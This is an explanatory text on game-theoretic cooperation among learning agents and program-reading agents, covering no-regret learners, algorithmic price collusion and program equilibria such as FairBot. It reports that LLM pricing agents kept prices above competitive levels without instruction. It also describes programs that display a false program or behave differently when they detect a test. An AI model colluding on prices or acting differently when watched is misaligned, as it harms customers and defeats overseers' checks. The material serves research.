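Damer and Gini's agent estimates its partner's attitude and sets its own 0.1 higher, within the range from 0 to 1. If both players do this, their attitudes rise gradually until they cooperate fully. If the partner is hostile, the agent's attitude stays near 0. It doesn't go below 0, because revenge would reduce the agent's own payoff.

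In the running game, an agent cooperates only if A is above 1/3, the same threshold as for the kind player earlier. Attitudes of 0 and 0.3 both lead to defection, so a partner who sees the defection can't tell them apart. Two agents that played only this game and started with no goodwill could therefore keep defecting. With 16 actions and changing payoffs, an agent with an attitude of 0.1 will sometimes choose an action that lowers its own payoff a little and raises its partner's a lot, and the partner can notice. Damer and Gini found that their estimates of the partner's attitude improved with the number of actions, because each choice rules out more alternatives.

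The agent makes these estimates with a *particle filter*. It keeps 400 guesses about the partner, each specifying the partner's attitude, the partner's belief about the agent's attitude, and the equilibrium the partner is playing. After each game, it gives more weight to the guesses that made the partner's move likely. When a few guesses have most of the weight, it draws a new set close to those few.

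Earlier learning methods often needed thousands of rounds of a single game, but this one gave useful estimates within 100 games. It also tolerated partners whose attitudes drifted. Even with a very large drift, its forecasts were about as good as predicting the partner's action correctly 55% of the time. Sudden changes were harder, and the agent couldn't learn anything useful if the partner had more than a 5% chance of being replaced after each game.

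The method limits the loss an agent plans for, but it doesn't guarantee the agent's payoff. An agent with an attitude of 0.1 gives up some of its own payoff only when it expects the other to gain at least ten times as much. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it never plans to give up more than 0.1 in a game. But it calculates this sacrifice from a prediction of what its partner will do, and it can lose more if the prediction is wrong. Damer and Gini address this risk separately in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, where the agent sets a safety margin according to how much risk it will tolerate and combines it with its confidence in the prediction.

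### Knowing the guarantee, and settling for it

All the budget rules require the agent to know its maximin value, because the surplus is measured from that value. Roman and colleagues say this is an obstacle to using ARCTIC in larger environments, where the value may be hard to compute. They add that ARCTIC needs a clear notion of what counts as cooperating. This is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Damer (2016) points out in *An Approach to Cooperation in General-Sum Normal Form Games* that it is often hard to tell which moves are cooperative in an arbitrary game.

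*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore about agents that have to learn their payoffs as they play and see only the payoff of the action they took. Such an agent can't keep its total loss relative to a single safe action, such as defecting, below a fixed limit and also do nearly as well, in the long run, as every other action. The paper shows that the agent can do both if its safe strategy meets a certain condition, which no single action meets. The theorem doesn't affect an agent that knows the payoffs of the running game, because all four payoffs are different and the agent can tell from its own payoff what the other player did.

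An agent can get a poor deal even if it knows its maximin value and never receives less. Roman and colleagues say that ARCTIC protects against adversaries, who want to hurt the agent, but not against partners who only want more for themselves. They call these partners exploitative, using the word more broadly than to mean leaving an agent with less than its maximin value.

Suppose an agent follows the budget rule and cooperates whenever its budget allows. Each time its partner cooperates, the agent's budget grows by 3, which is enough for three rounds of its own cooperation. A partner who knows this can cooperate in just over a third of the rounds, and the agent will still cooperate in all of them. The agent then averages slightly more than 1 per round, so its guarantee holds, while the partner averages almost 3.67, more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

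The agent could refuse such a deal by insisting on a larger share, but it would need a standard of fairness as well as a guarantee. Two agents with different standards might fail to cooperate even though both would gain from cooperating. Roman and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

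## What happens when learning agents drop actions that keep doing worse?

Many programs that set prices or bid in auctions track how well each action has done and shift toward the ones that did better, without analysing the game they are playing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a program usually learns to avoid the dominated action without being programmed to, because cooperating does worse than defecting in every round.

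### Regret and cooperation

Researchers often judge a learner by its *external regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the other players' moves held fixed. A learner is *no-regret* if its average external regret per round shrinks toward zero over a long game, whatever the other players do.

In the running game, defecting is always the best single action in hindsight, because it would have earned the learner 1 more in each round where it cooperated. The learner's average regret is therefore the share of rounds in which it cooperated, so for a no-regret learner that share must approach zero. The same conclusion holds for other Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, because each act of cooperation adds either T − R or P − S to the total regret, and both are positive.

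Holding the other player's moves fixed gives odd results when that player would have reacted to different moves. Two players who cooperate for 1,000 rounds get 3,000 each. Constant defection would have earned 4,000 against a partner who kept cooperating regardless, so each player has a regret of 1,000. But if the partner was playing Grim, constant defection would have earned only 1,003.

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) proves a more general result using *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over combinations of actions under which no player would expect to gain by ignoring the draw and always playing one fixed action. It is looser than correlated equilibrium, in which players see their own recommended action before deciding whether to follow it. When every player is a no-regret learner, the long-run frequencies with which they play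 each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

The result covers games in which the first player has a dominant action, the second has one given the first player's choice, and so on. In any coarse correlated equilibrium, the first player plays the dominant action, since otherwise that player would have positive regret. The same argument then applies to each later player in turn. This leaves only the game's Nash equilibrium, so no-regret learners converge to it. These games include the Prisoner's Dilemma and the earlier game in which Row has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and Column has Stag Hunt payoffs. In the second game, two no-regret learners end up with 1 each instead of 3 and 4.

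The learners' owners can change this by letting the learners pay each other. As Row did in the earlier example, Row's learner can defect and pay Column's learner slightly more than 1 whenever Column's learner cooperates. Column's learner then earns more by cooperating, so it settles on that. Column's owner might try to bribe Row's learner in return, but Kolumbus and colleagues show that Row's owner can block this by having Row's learner pay a very large amount whenever it cooperates itself.

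### Domination-Avoiding learners

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) instead require a learner to almost stop playing actions that have nearly always done worse than some other action.

An action is *δ-empirically dominated* if some other action did better in all but at most a share δ of the rounds so far. If δ is 0.01, for example, the other action did better in at least 990 of the first 1,000 rounds. A learner is *Domination-Avoiding* if, for every ε above 0, there is some δ above 0 for which it plays δ-empirically dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds. This must hold on average in every sufficiently long game, against any opponent.

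In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating does worse than defecting in every round, so it is empirically dominated from the start for any δ. The learner's share of cooperation must therefore shrink to zero.

Nisan and Zerah prove that several familiar kinds of learner qualify:

- *Fictitious play* chooses the best response to how often the others have played each action so far.
- *Mean-based learners* rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind another's. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, introduced this class, which includes several standard no-regret algorithms.
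- *Multiplicative weights* gives each action a weight that grows with its payoffs, and plays actions in proportion to their weights. It qualifies even when its learning rate falls over time, although it is then no longer mean-based.
- *No-swap-regret learners* would have gained almost nothing, on average, by replacing any one of their actions with another every time they played it.

Cooperation can disappear quickly under multiplicative weights. Suppose that after each round the learner multiplies each action's weight by e raised to 0.1 times the payoff that action would have earned. Cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting, so its weight relative to defecting falls by about 10% per round, whatever the partner does. A learner that starts by cooperating half the time does so less than 1% of the time after 50 rounds. Even if the game never ends, it cooperates about seven times in total,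 on average.

A Domination-Avoiding learner does badly against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move, so in a long game both cooperate in the same share of rounds, p. The earlier formula then gives the learner an average payoff of 1 + 3p − p = 1 + 2p. Always cooperating would earn 3, but the learner ends up near 1 because its p shrinks to zero.

Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises it by 3 in the next, when tit-for-tat cooperates in response. The learner counts the loss against cooperating. But the gain raises the next round's payoffs for both actions equally, so it never affects the comparison between them.

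### Memory doesn't help, but foresight can

Giving the learner a memory does not solve this. Suppose it runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each possible outcome of the previous round, so that it can treat a partner who has just cooperated differently from one who has just defected. Cooperating still earns 1 less than defecting after every outcome, so each copy learns to defect. Nisan and Zerah prove the general result that a learner is itself Domination-Avoiding if it runs a separate Domination-Avoiding algorithm for each of finitely many situations.

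*Q-learning* avoids this outcome because it also takes future payoffs into account. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action in each situation as the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and it faces tit-for-tat, which is about to cooperate. Cooperating from now on is worth 30. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation brings 4 now, 0 in the next round and 3 in each later round, which is worth 28.3 after discounting. A Q-learner with accurate estimates therefore cooperates.

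Nisan and Zerah compare Domination-Avoiding learners to children who fail the marshmallow test, which requires delaying gratification. Such a learner can't choose an action that looks bad now, even if it leads to larger gains later. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of the class of Domination-Avoiding learners, and they expect sufficiently clever agents to fall outside that class.

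Foresight makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. When both players are learning, each has to estimate the future while the other is changing, whereas a partner like tit-for-tat stays fixed. When Roman and colleagues paired standard reinforcement learners with their own type, the learners ended up at almost exactly the mutual-defection score.

### A market where cooperation harms customers

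In larger games, Domination-Avoiding learners can drop actions that aren't dominated at the start:

1. A strictly dominated action does worse than some alternative in every round, so the learners almost stop playing it.
2. Another action may have been worth playing only because opponents sometimes used the action they have now dropped. Once those rounds become rare, it does worse than some alternative nearly every time.
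3. The learners then drop this action too, which may make further actions unprofitable.

Nisan and Zerah prove that this process removes every action that iterated elimination would remove, provided that at each step a single other action dominates the one being removed. The agents don't need to know each other's payoffs. In the Trust game described earlier, a dominance-avoiding agent may invest because it doesn't predict what the other player will do. If both players are Domination-Avoiding learners, the second player stops sharing, and the investor then learns to stop investing.

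The theorem applies when a single action dominates another. In the Traveler's Dilemma, only a mixture of claims strictly dominates the claim of 100, so the theorem doesn't rule out any claim there.

Nisan and Zerah apply the result to two firms that repeatedly set prices. The cheaper firm gets more customers, but not all of them. In the simplest version, production is free and everyone buys from one firm or the other. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r gets a share 1/(1 + e^(p − r)) of the customers.

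If both charge 10, each earns 5 per customer in the market. If only one firm cuts its price to 9, it earns about 6.6. If prices can take any value, the only equilibrium is for both to charge 2, which earns each firm 1.

Now suppose the firms can charge only whole numbers from 1 to 10. Charging 9 strictly dominates charging 10. Once neither firm charges 10, charging 8 dominates charging 9, and this continues until every price above 3 is eliminated. Charging 2 also dominates charging 1, so only 2 and 3 remain. Nisan and Zerah prove more generally that the learners' prices end up within two price steps of the competitive price. In their simulations with 15 possible prices and a million rounds, multiplicative weights and another standard no-regret algorithm both settled on the competitive price.

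By contrast, Q-learners in a 2020 study by Calvano and co-authors typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, as Nisan and Zerah report. They could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but each could learn that a price cut now would lead to low prices later.

Language models can also keep prices high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. They also found that seemingly harmless phrases in the agents' instructions substantially affected how high prices went. Their analysis identified concern about price wars as one cause, a sort of foresight that Domination-Avoiding learners lack. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous collusion, meaning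 that prices rise above the competitive level even though nobody designed the agents to collude.

The firms lose by failing to cooperate, but their customers pay less. In the simplest version of the market, every customer buys regardless of price, so customers keep every dollar the firms lose. A regulator might therefore want pricing programs to be Domination-Avoiding. In other settings, such as routing traffic through a network, the same property could prevent cooperation that would benefit everyone.

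### Why low external regret isn't always enough

Nisan and Zerah prove that low external regret does not rule out collusion, even though standard no-regret algorithms reached the competitive price. In their construction, both firms charge the same price in every round, switching together between a high price and a much higher one.

Suppose both firms in the simple market charge 3 for ten rounds, then 30 for one round, and repeat this pattern. Each gets half the customers, so it earns 1.5 in each of the first ten rounds and 15 in the eleventh, or 30 per cycle. Could a firm have earned more by always charging one fixed price?

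- The best fixed price near 3 is about 2.7. It earns about 18 over the eleven rounds, because it gains little when the rival charges 3 and wastes the chance to earn a lot when the rival charges 30.
- The best fixed price near 30 is about 27. It earns almost 26 in the eleventh round and practically nothing in the other ten.

Neither comes close to 30, so the firms have no external regret even though they never charge less than 3. Nisan and Zerah can choose the two prices so that both are as high as they like. A no-regret learner could sustain the pattern by following it until its rival departs from it, then switching permanently to multiplicative weights. Ordinary algorithms are unlikely to follow the pattern by chance, but the no-regret property alone doesn't rule it out.

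A firm would earn more if it charged 27 whenever it now charges 30 and left its other prices unchanged. No-swap-regret learners have to account for this kind of replacement, so they can't sustain the pattern. Domination-Avoiding learners can't either, because 27 earns more than 30 in every round.

Piliouras and colleagues prove that in some congestion games and other well-studied games, specially chosen no-regret learners can all play strictly dominated actions in every round while their average regret vanishes as fast as possible.

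A small game built from the running payoffs shows how this can happen. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and also picks a colour. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the game is the same for both.

| | Partner cooperates in red | Partner cooperates in blue | Partner defects in either colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate in red** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cooperate in blue** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
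| **Defect in red** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Defect in blue** | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Defecting in a colour always earns 1 more than cooperating in that colour, so both ways of cooperating are strictly dominated. Suppose the players alternate between cooperating in red and cooperating in blue, always matching each other's colour. Each gets 3 per round. Always defecting in red would have earned 4 in red rounds and 1 in blue rounds, an average of 2.5, and always defecting in blue would have earned the same average. The players therefore have no external regret, even though every action they take is strictly dominated.

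None of this can happen in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coloured game and the pricing market, an action that would improve some rounds does badly in the others, so no single action improves the whole sequence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting would have improved every round in which the learner cooperated and made none worse, so every act of cooperation adds to the learner's regret.

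### Does dropping dominated actions protect a learner?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner that almost stops cooperating is safe in the long run. If it cooperates in a share p of rounds, its average payoff is at least 1 − p, and its opponent's is at most 1 + 3p. As p shrinks toward 0, both bounds approach 1, the learner's maximin value.

In other games, a Domination-Avoiding learner can do much worse than its maximin value. Fictitious play, for example, is Domination-Avoiding, but in rock-paper-scissors an opponent who knows its rule, including how it breaks ties, can predict each move and win every round. The learner then averages −1 instead of the 0 that random play would guarantee.

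No-regret learners avoid this kind of exploitation over a long game. Whatever moves the opponent makes, they do nearly as well as the best fixed action, which averages at least the maximin value. But an opponent may still be able to manipulate them into accepting a poor deal.

Suppose a seller offers an item 2,000 times to a buyer who values it at 50 cents. In the first 1,000 rounds, the seller gives the item away free whenever the buyer bids. In the next 1,000, the seller charges a dollar. A mean-based buyer compares the totals that bidding and not bidding have earned so far. Bidding has earned $500 by the halfway point and loses 50 cents a round after that, so its total stays ahead until the end and the buyer keeps paying twice what the item is worth. The seller collects $1,000, the full value of all 2,000 items, and the buyer's net gain is zero.

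Avoiding empirically dominated actions doesn't prevent this, because bidding has done better than not bidding in at least half of the rounds so far. The buyer isn't exploited in the narrow sense, since never bidding would also have earned 0.

A seller who knew the buyer's value could have earned the same by charging 50 cents every time. The method is much more useful when the value changes from round to round and only the buyer knows it. Braverman and colleagues show that a seller can then collect almost the whole expected value from a mean-based buyer by carefully timing the good and bad offers. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers.

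The natural benchmark for how much an opponent can gain in other games is the *Stackelberg value*, the most that a player can earn by committing to one strategy and letting the other player best respond. It was 3.5 in the earlier example where Row gained by committing to a coin toss. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) summarises known results showing that, against a mean-based learner, an opponent who varies its play over time can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round.

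Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. They also show that when the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the Stackelberg value is 1, no opponent can therefore average more than 1 in the long run against any no-regret learner.

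Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If a learning algorithm doesn't guarantee low swap regret, then in some game an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. The game may need many actions, so such a learner isn't necessarily easy to manipulate in practice.

Players' behaviour can keep changing chaotically even as their swap regret vanishes, as in the games Piliouras and colleagues describe, which have six players with two actions each. Low swap regret also doesn't help a learner cooperate with tit-for-tat. The learner's average payoff still falls to about 1.

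### Learning to cooperate with a partner who adapts

To do well with tit-for-tat, a learner needs a measure of success that accounts for its partner's reactions. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use one called *adaptive regret*. It is how much higher the learner's long-run average payoff would have been if it had followed the best of a given set of strategies from the beginning, with the partner reacting to that strategy instead. A learner that keeps defecting against tit-for-tat has almost no external regret, but its adaptive regret is about 2, because always cooperating would have earned an average of 3 instead of 1.

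No learner can guarantee low adaptive regret against every partner, because some partners never forgive a defection. If a partner may be playing Grim, defecting once to test it could end cooperation for good. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only *open-ended* partners. A partner is open-ended if, once the learner settles permanently on one of the strategies in the set, its long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what happened before. Tit-for-tat is open-ended when the set consists of always cooperating and always defecting, since always cooperating brings an average of 3 and always defecting an average of 1, whatever has happened before.

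Loftin and Oliehoek use a game in which each player picks one of N actions, where N is at least 3, and the learner gets 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm, they construct an open-ended partner with which the learner earns less than the best fixed action. When N is 3, the shortfall per round can be made to exceed any number below 1/18. This bound rises to 0.32 when N is 10 and approaches 1/2 as N grows.

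The partner depends on how the learner explores:

- Some learners eventually settle on one action. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, it rewards only one action, by matching it whenever the learner has just played it. The partner picks the action that the learner was least likely to settle on, so the learner probably never discovers the reward.
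- Other learners never stop switching. The partner predicts how long the learner will stay with its current action and starts matching only after that. The learner keeps giving up too soon, so it almost always sees random play.

For learners that may do either, Loftin and Oliehoek choose whichever of these partners does more damage.

The result depends on demanding assumptions. The partner's designer knows the learner's algorithm, and the partner need not have any interest in its own payoff. For learners that might either settle or keep switching, the partner's strategy may be one that no computer could carry out. It is not known whether some learner can succeed with every partner that a computer could run. The game also has at least three actions, none of them dominated, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the Prisoner's Dilemma.

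A learner can do better if it knows that its partner responds within a fixed time. Loftin and Oliehoek describe an earlier algorithm that does so by testing strategies over longer and longer stretches. Against tit-for-tat, 100 rounds of cooperating give an average payoff of almost 3 and 100 rounds of defecting give about 1, so the learner finds that cooperating is better. But many partners that are themselves learning don't respond within a fixed time. A partner using fictitious play, for instance, changes its behaviour more slowly the longer the game has lasted.

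Loftin and Oliehoek suggest replacing the fixed time limit with the assumption that the partner adapts only when it expects to benefit. They leave open whether a learner could then guarantee low regret. In their impossibility proof, the learner has to discover its partner's strategy through play, while the partner's designer knows the learner's algorithm from the start.

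## Can an agent that reads its counterpart's program cooperate without being exploited?

An agent that can read its partner's program doesn't have to sacrifice payoff in trial rounds to learn whether the partner will return its cooperation. Computer scientists study this possibility with *program games*, in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses an action in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are unchanged, but the players choose programs instead of actions.

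A program that always cooperates is still a poor choice. It gets 0 against a program that always defects, and against any opponent that ignores what it reads, it does 1 worse than always defecting. But a player can now submit a program that cooperates only if the other program will. The original proof doesn't cover this option, because it holds the other player's action fixed, and here that action may depend on the program the player submits. People make similar conditional promises. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each side commits to honour the contract if the other does too.

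### Cooperating only with an exact copy

A computer can both run a program and compare its text with another program's. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this to build a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If only one player submits it, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching from the matching pair, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

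The program is also fully safe. It cooperates only with an identical program, which cooperates too, so it never gets less than 1. Two fully safe agents that read each other's programs can therefore cooperate in a single round, whereas in the ordinary repeated game they could never begin to cooperate, even over a million rounds.

Tennenholtz extends the result to all finite games. A program equilibrium can produce any expected payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. The programs contain the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player, and they punish any player whose program differs from the rest.

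This method is weak because it compares the programs' text instead of their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect on each other if a comment in one of them is changed, even though comments don't affect what a program does. If programmers wrote ten equally common versions, a program would meet its own version one time in ten and get an average payoff of only 1.2. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

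### Proving that the other will cooperate

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it too is perfectly safe.

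It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each would find it and therefore cooperate. So if the statement "both cooperate" has a proof, it is true.
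2. Step 1 relies only on how the two programs work, so the proof system can itself prove that "if this statement has a proof, it is true".
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself.
4. So there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each finds it, and they cooperate.

The argument doesn't work equally well for defection, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation, not proofs of defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies FairBot's mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other program will defect. Two copies of this program defect on each other.

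When FairBot meets its mirror image, a program with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, FairBot defects and the other cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by applying the same swap to both programs and to every proof in their system. This turns each program into the other and each valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates when the other program defects, FairBot must be the one that defects.

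A real program can't search for proofs forever, but it can check every proof up to some maximum length. Two FairBots that do this still cooperate if the maximum is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues used this version and verified their results with Lean, a proof-checking program.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which also requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, while FairBot passes. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails. This requires assuming that the original proof system contains no contradictions,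 so PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger system for the second proof.

The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Exact copy only | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exact copy only** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
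| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, but not against every possible program. For example, FairBot would do better against a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators.

A dominance-avoiding agent can submit FairBot, because FairBot is a best reply to itself and a best reply is never strictly dominated. As with commitment and repeated play, this works only if the agent applies its rule to the choice of a whole program. An agent that read the other program before applying the rule to its own action would defect, since a payoff of 4 is better than 3. FairBot would find no proof that this agent cooperates, so it would defect too.

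### Simulating the other program

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Running the network to see what it does is much easier. But if two programs each start by simulating the other, each simulation starts another, and the process never ends.

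*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below, so both original programs always cooperate. Each original program sets off a chain of 19 simulations on average if ε is 0.05, and 99 if ε is 0.01.

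Against a constant defector, the program cooperates only with probability ε. The defector therefore expects

4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε,

which is less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating, as long as ε is below 2/3. Cooperating only some of the time doesn't pay either. If the other program cooperates with probability q, this one cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the other player expects

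1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

When ε is below 2/3, this rises with q, so the best reply is to cooperate for certain.

The expected payoff of Oesterheld's program is 1 − ε + (2 + ε)q, which is never less than 1 − ε, so the program is epsilon-safe as defined earlier. With ε at 0.05, its worst-case expected payoff is 0.95, and two copies get 3 each. In the ordinary one-round game, two agents that accept the same risk can cooperate at most one time in twenty, for an expected payoff of 1.10 each. That limit applies whatever the partner does, whereas Oesterheld's program cooperates that rarely only when its partner defects.

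Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. But tit-for-tat loses 1 in its first round against a defector. Oesterheld's program usually makes its opening move inside a simulation, where the move doesn't affect its payoff, so its expected loss is only ε.

The method is harder to extend to larger groups. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, so each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.9 new simulations each, which grows to an average of over 600 ten levels down.

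Simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random, doesn't always work. Suppose a player simulates a second player and sees it defect. The second player may have defected unprovoked, or may be punishing a third player for defecting, so the first player can't tell whom to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many levels of simulation to run, and removes numbers from the start before passing it to the programs it simulates, so those programs run fewer levels. These programs can reach any combination of average payoffs in which every player gets more than the others can limit them to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs relying on simulation can't reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

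### Cooperating with similar players

Agents rarely have full access to each other's programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that two players can cooperate even when each sees only a single number, a noisy measure of how much their policies differ.

One of their examples uses the running payoffs. Each player picks a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each player and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4. The first player then cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, and the second if its noise is at most 1/2, so they cooperate with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2.

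If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers its threshold by a small amount x. Row now cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, because its threshold has fallen and the measured difference has risen. Column sees a larger difference too, so it cooperates with probability 1 − x. Row's expected payoff is

1 + 3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 3 − x,

so Row loses by trying to defect more often.

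Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that this example has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, both thresholds are 0 or lower and both players always defect. In the other, both players choose the same threshold θ (theta), which can be anywhere above 0 and up to the maximum noise, which is 1 here. Each player then cooperates with probability θ and has an expected payoff of 1 + 2θ.

Observing only similarity protects a player much less than reading the whole program. Suppose Row has a threshold of 1 and Column chooses 1/2. Column always defects, but Row still cooperates half the time and gets only 0.5. Column gets 2.5, less than the 3 it could have had by matching Row, but a hostile player might accept that. Against opponents who also use thresholds, a player with threshold θ can get as little as 1 − θ/2. A player willing to risk only 0.05 must keep θ at 0.1 or below, and two players at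 0.1 get 1.2 each.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complicated one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended up defecting, with an average score of −5.26. This is unsurprising, because a policy of cooperating with similar players raises a player's score only if the other player already follows it.

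In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average over all 28 was −2.77, a little over half of the available gain. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training but then partly unlearned this behavior, so the method is not yet reliable.

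### Is the program on display the one that runs?

Suppose Row shows Column the text of FairBot but secretly runs a program that always defects. Column's FairBot then cooperates and gets 0. If Column knows Row could do this, the text gives Column no reason to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the other player. Then, if players don't randomise, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. To cooperate, players therefore need some way to verify that the program they read is the one that will choose their counterpart's action.

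Testing a program in advance has a similar weakness, because a program that recognises the test can cooperate during it and defect in the real game. An opponent can exploit Oesterheld's program this way if it can tell when it is being simulated. Oesterheld's program would then always cooperate and get 0, so its guarantee of 1 − ε holds only if the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game.

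Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Duclaux and colleagues simulated games among eight programs, using the running payoffs, each reduced by 1. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. A conditional program cooperated if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with added up to at least a required level.

When programs required 80% certainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as more successful programs became more common. When programs required full certainty, cooperation emerged only if the signal removed all the uncertainty. These figures depend on the eight programs and on how the signal worked, so they don't indicate how much transparency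 real agents would need. A program that accepts less than full certainty can also be exploited, because its opponent may be one of the less likely programs.

### Agreeing on which programs to use

Agents that read each other's programs can cooperate, but cooperation isn't guaranteed. Two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium, as in the repeated game. Tennenholtz's theorem also allows unequal equilibria, such as one in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates only half the time.

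There is some evidence that such programs would come to cooperate. When the eight programs could read each other fully, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation, but every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. In most, the FairBot-like program survived alongside an unconditional cooperator and one other cooperative program. All three get the same payoff when they meet each other, so nothing drives out the unconditional cooperator, even though defectors can exploit it. PrudentBot would avoid this by defecting against unconditional cooperators.

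Programs by different designers may also fail to recognise each other as cooperative. The exact-copy program defects against every other program, including FairBot. But Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, under certain conditions, use different proof systems. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that Oesterheld's program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium.

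### Can language models read and write such programs?

Language models can read code that is too complicated for a simple proof search, but they make mistakes. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

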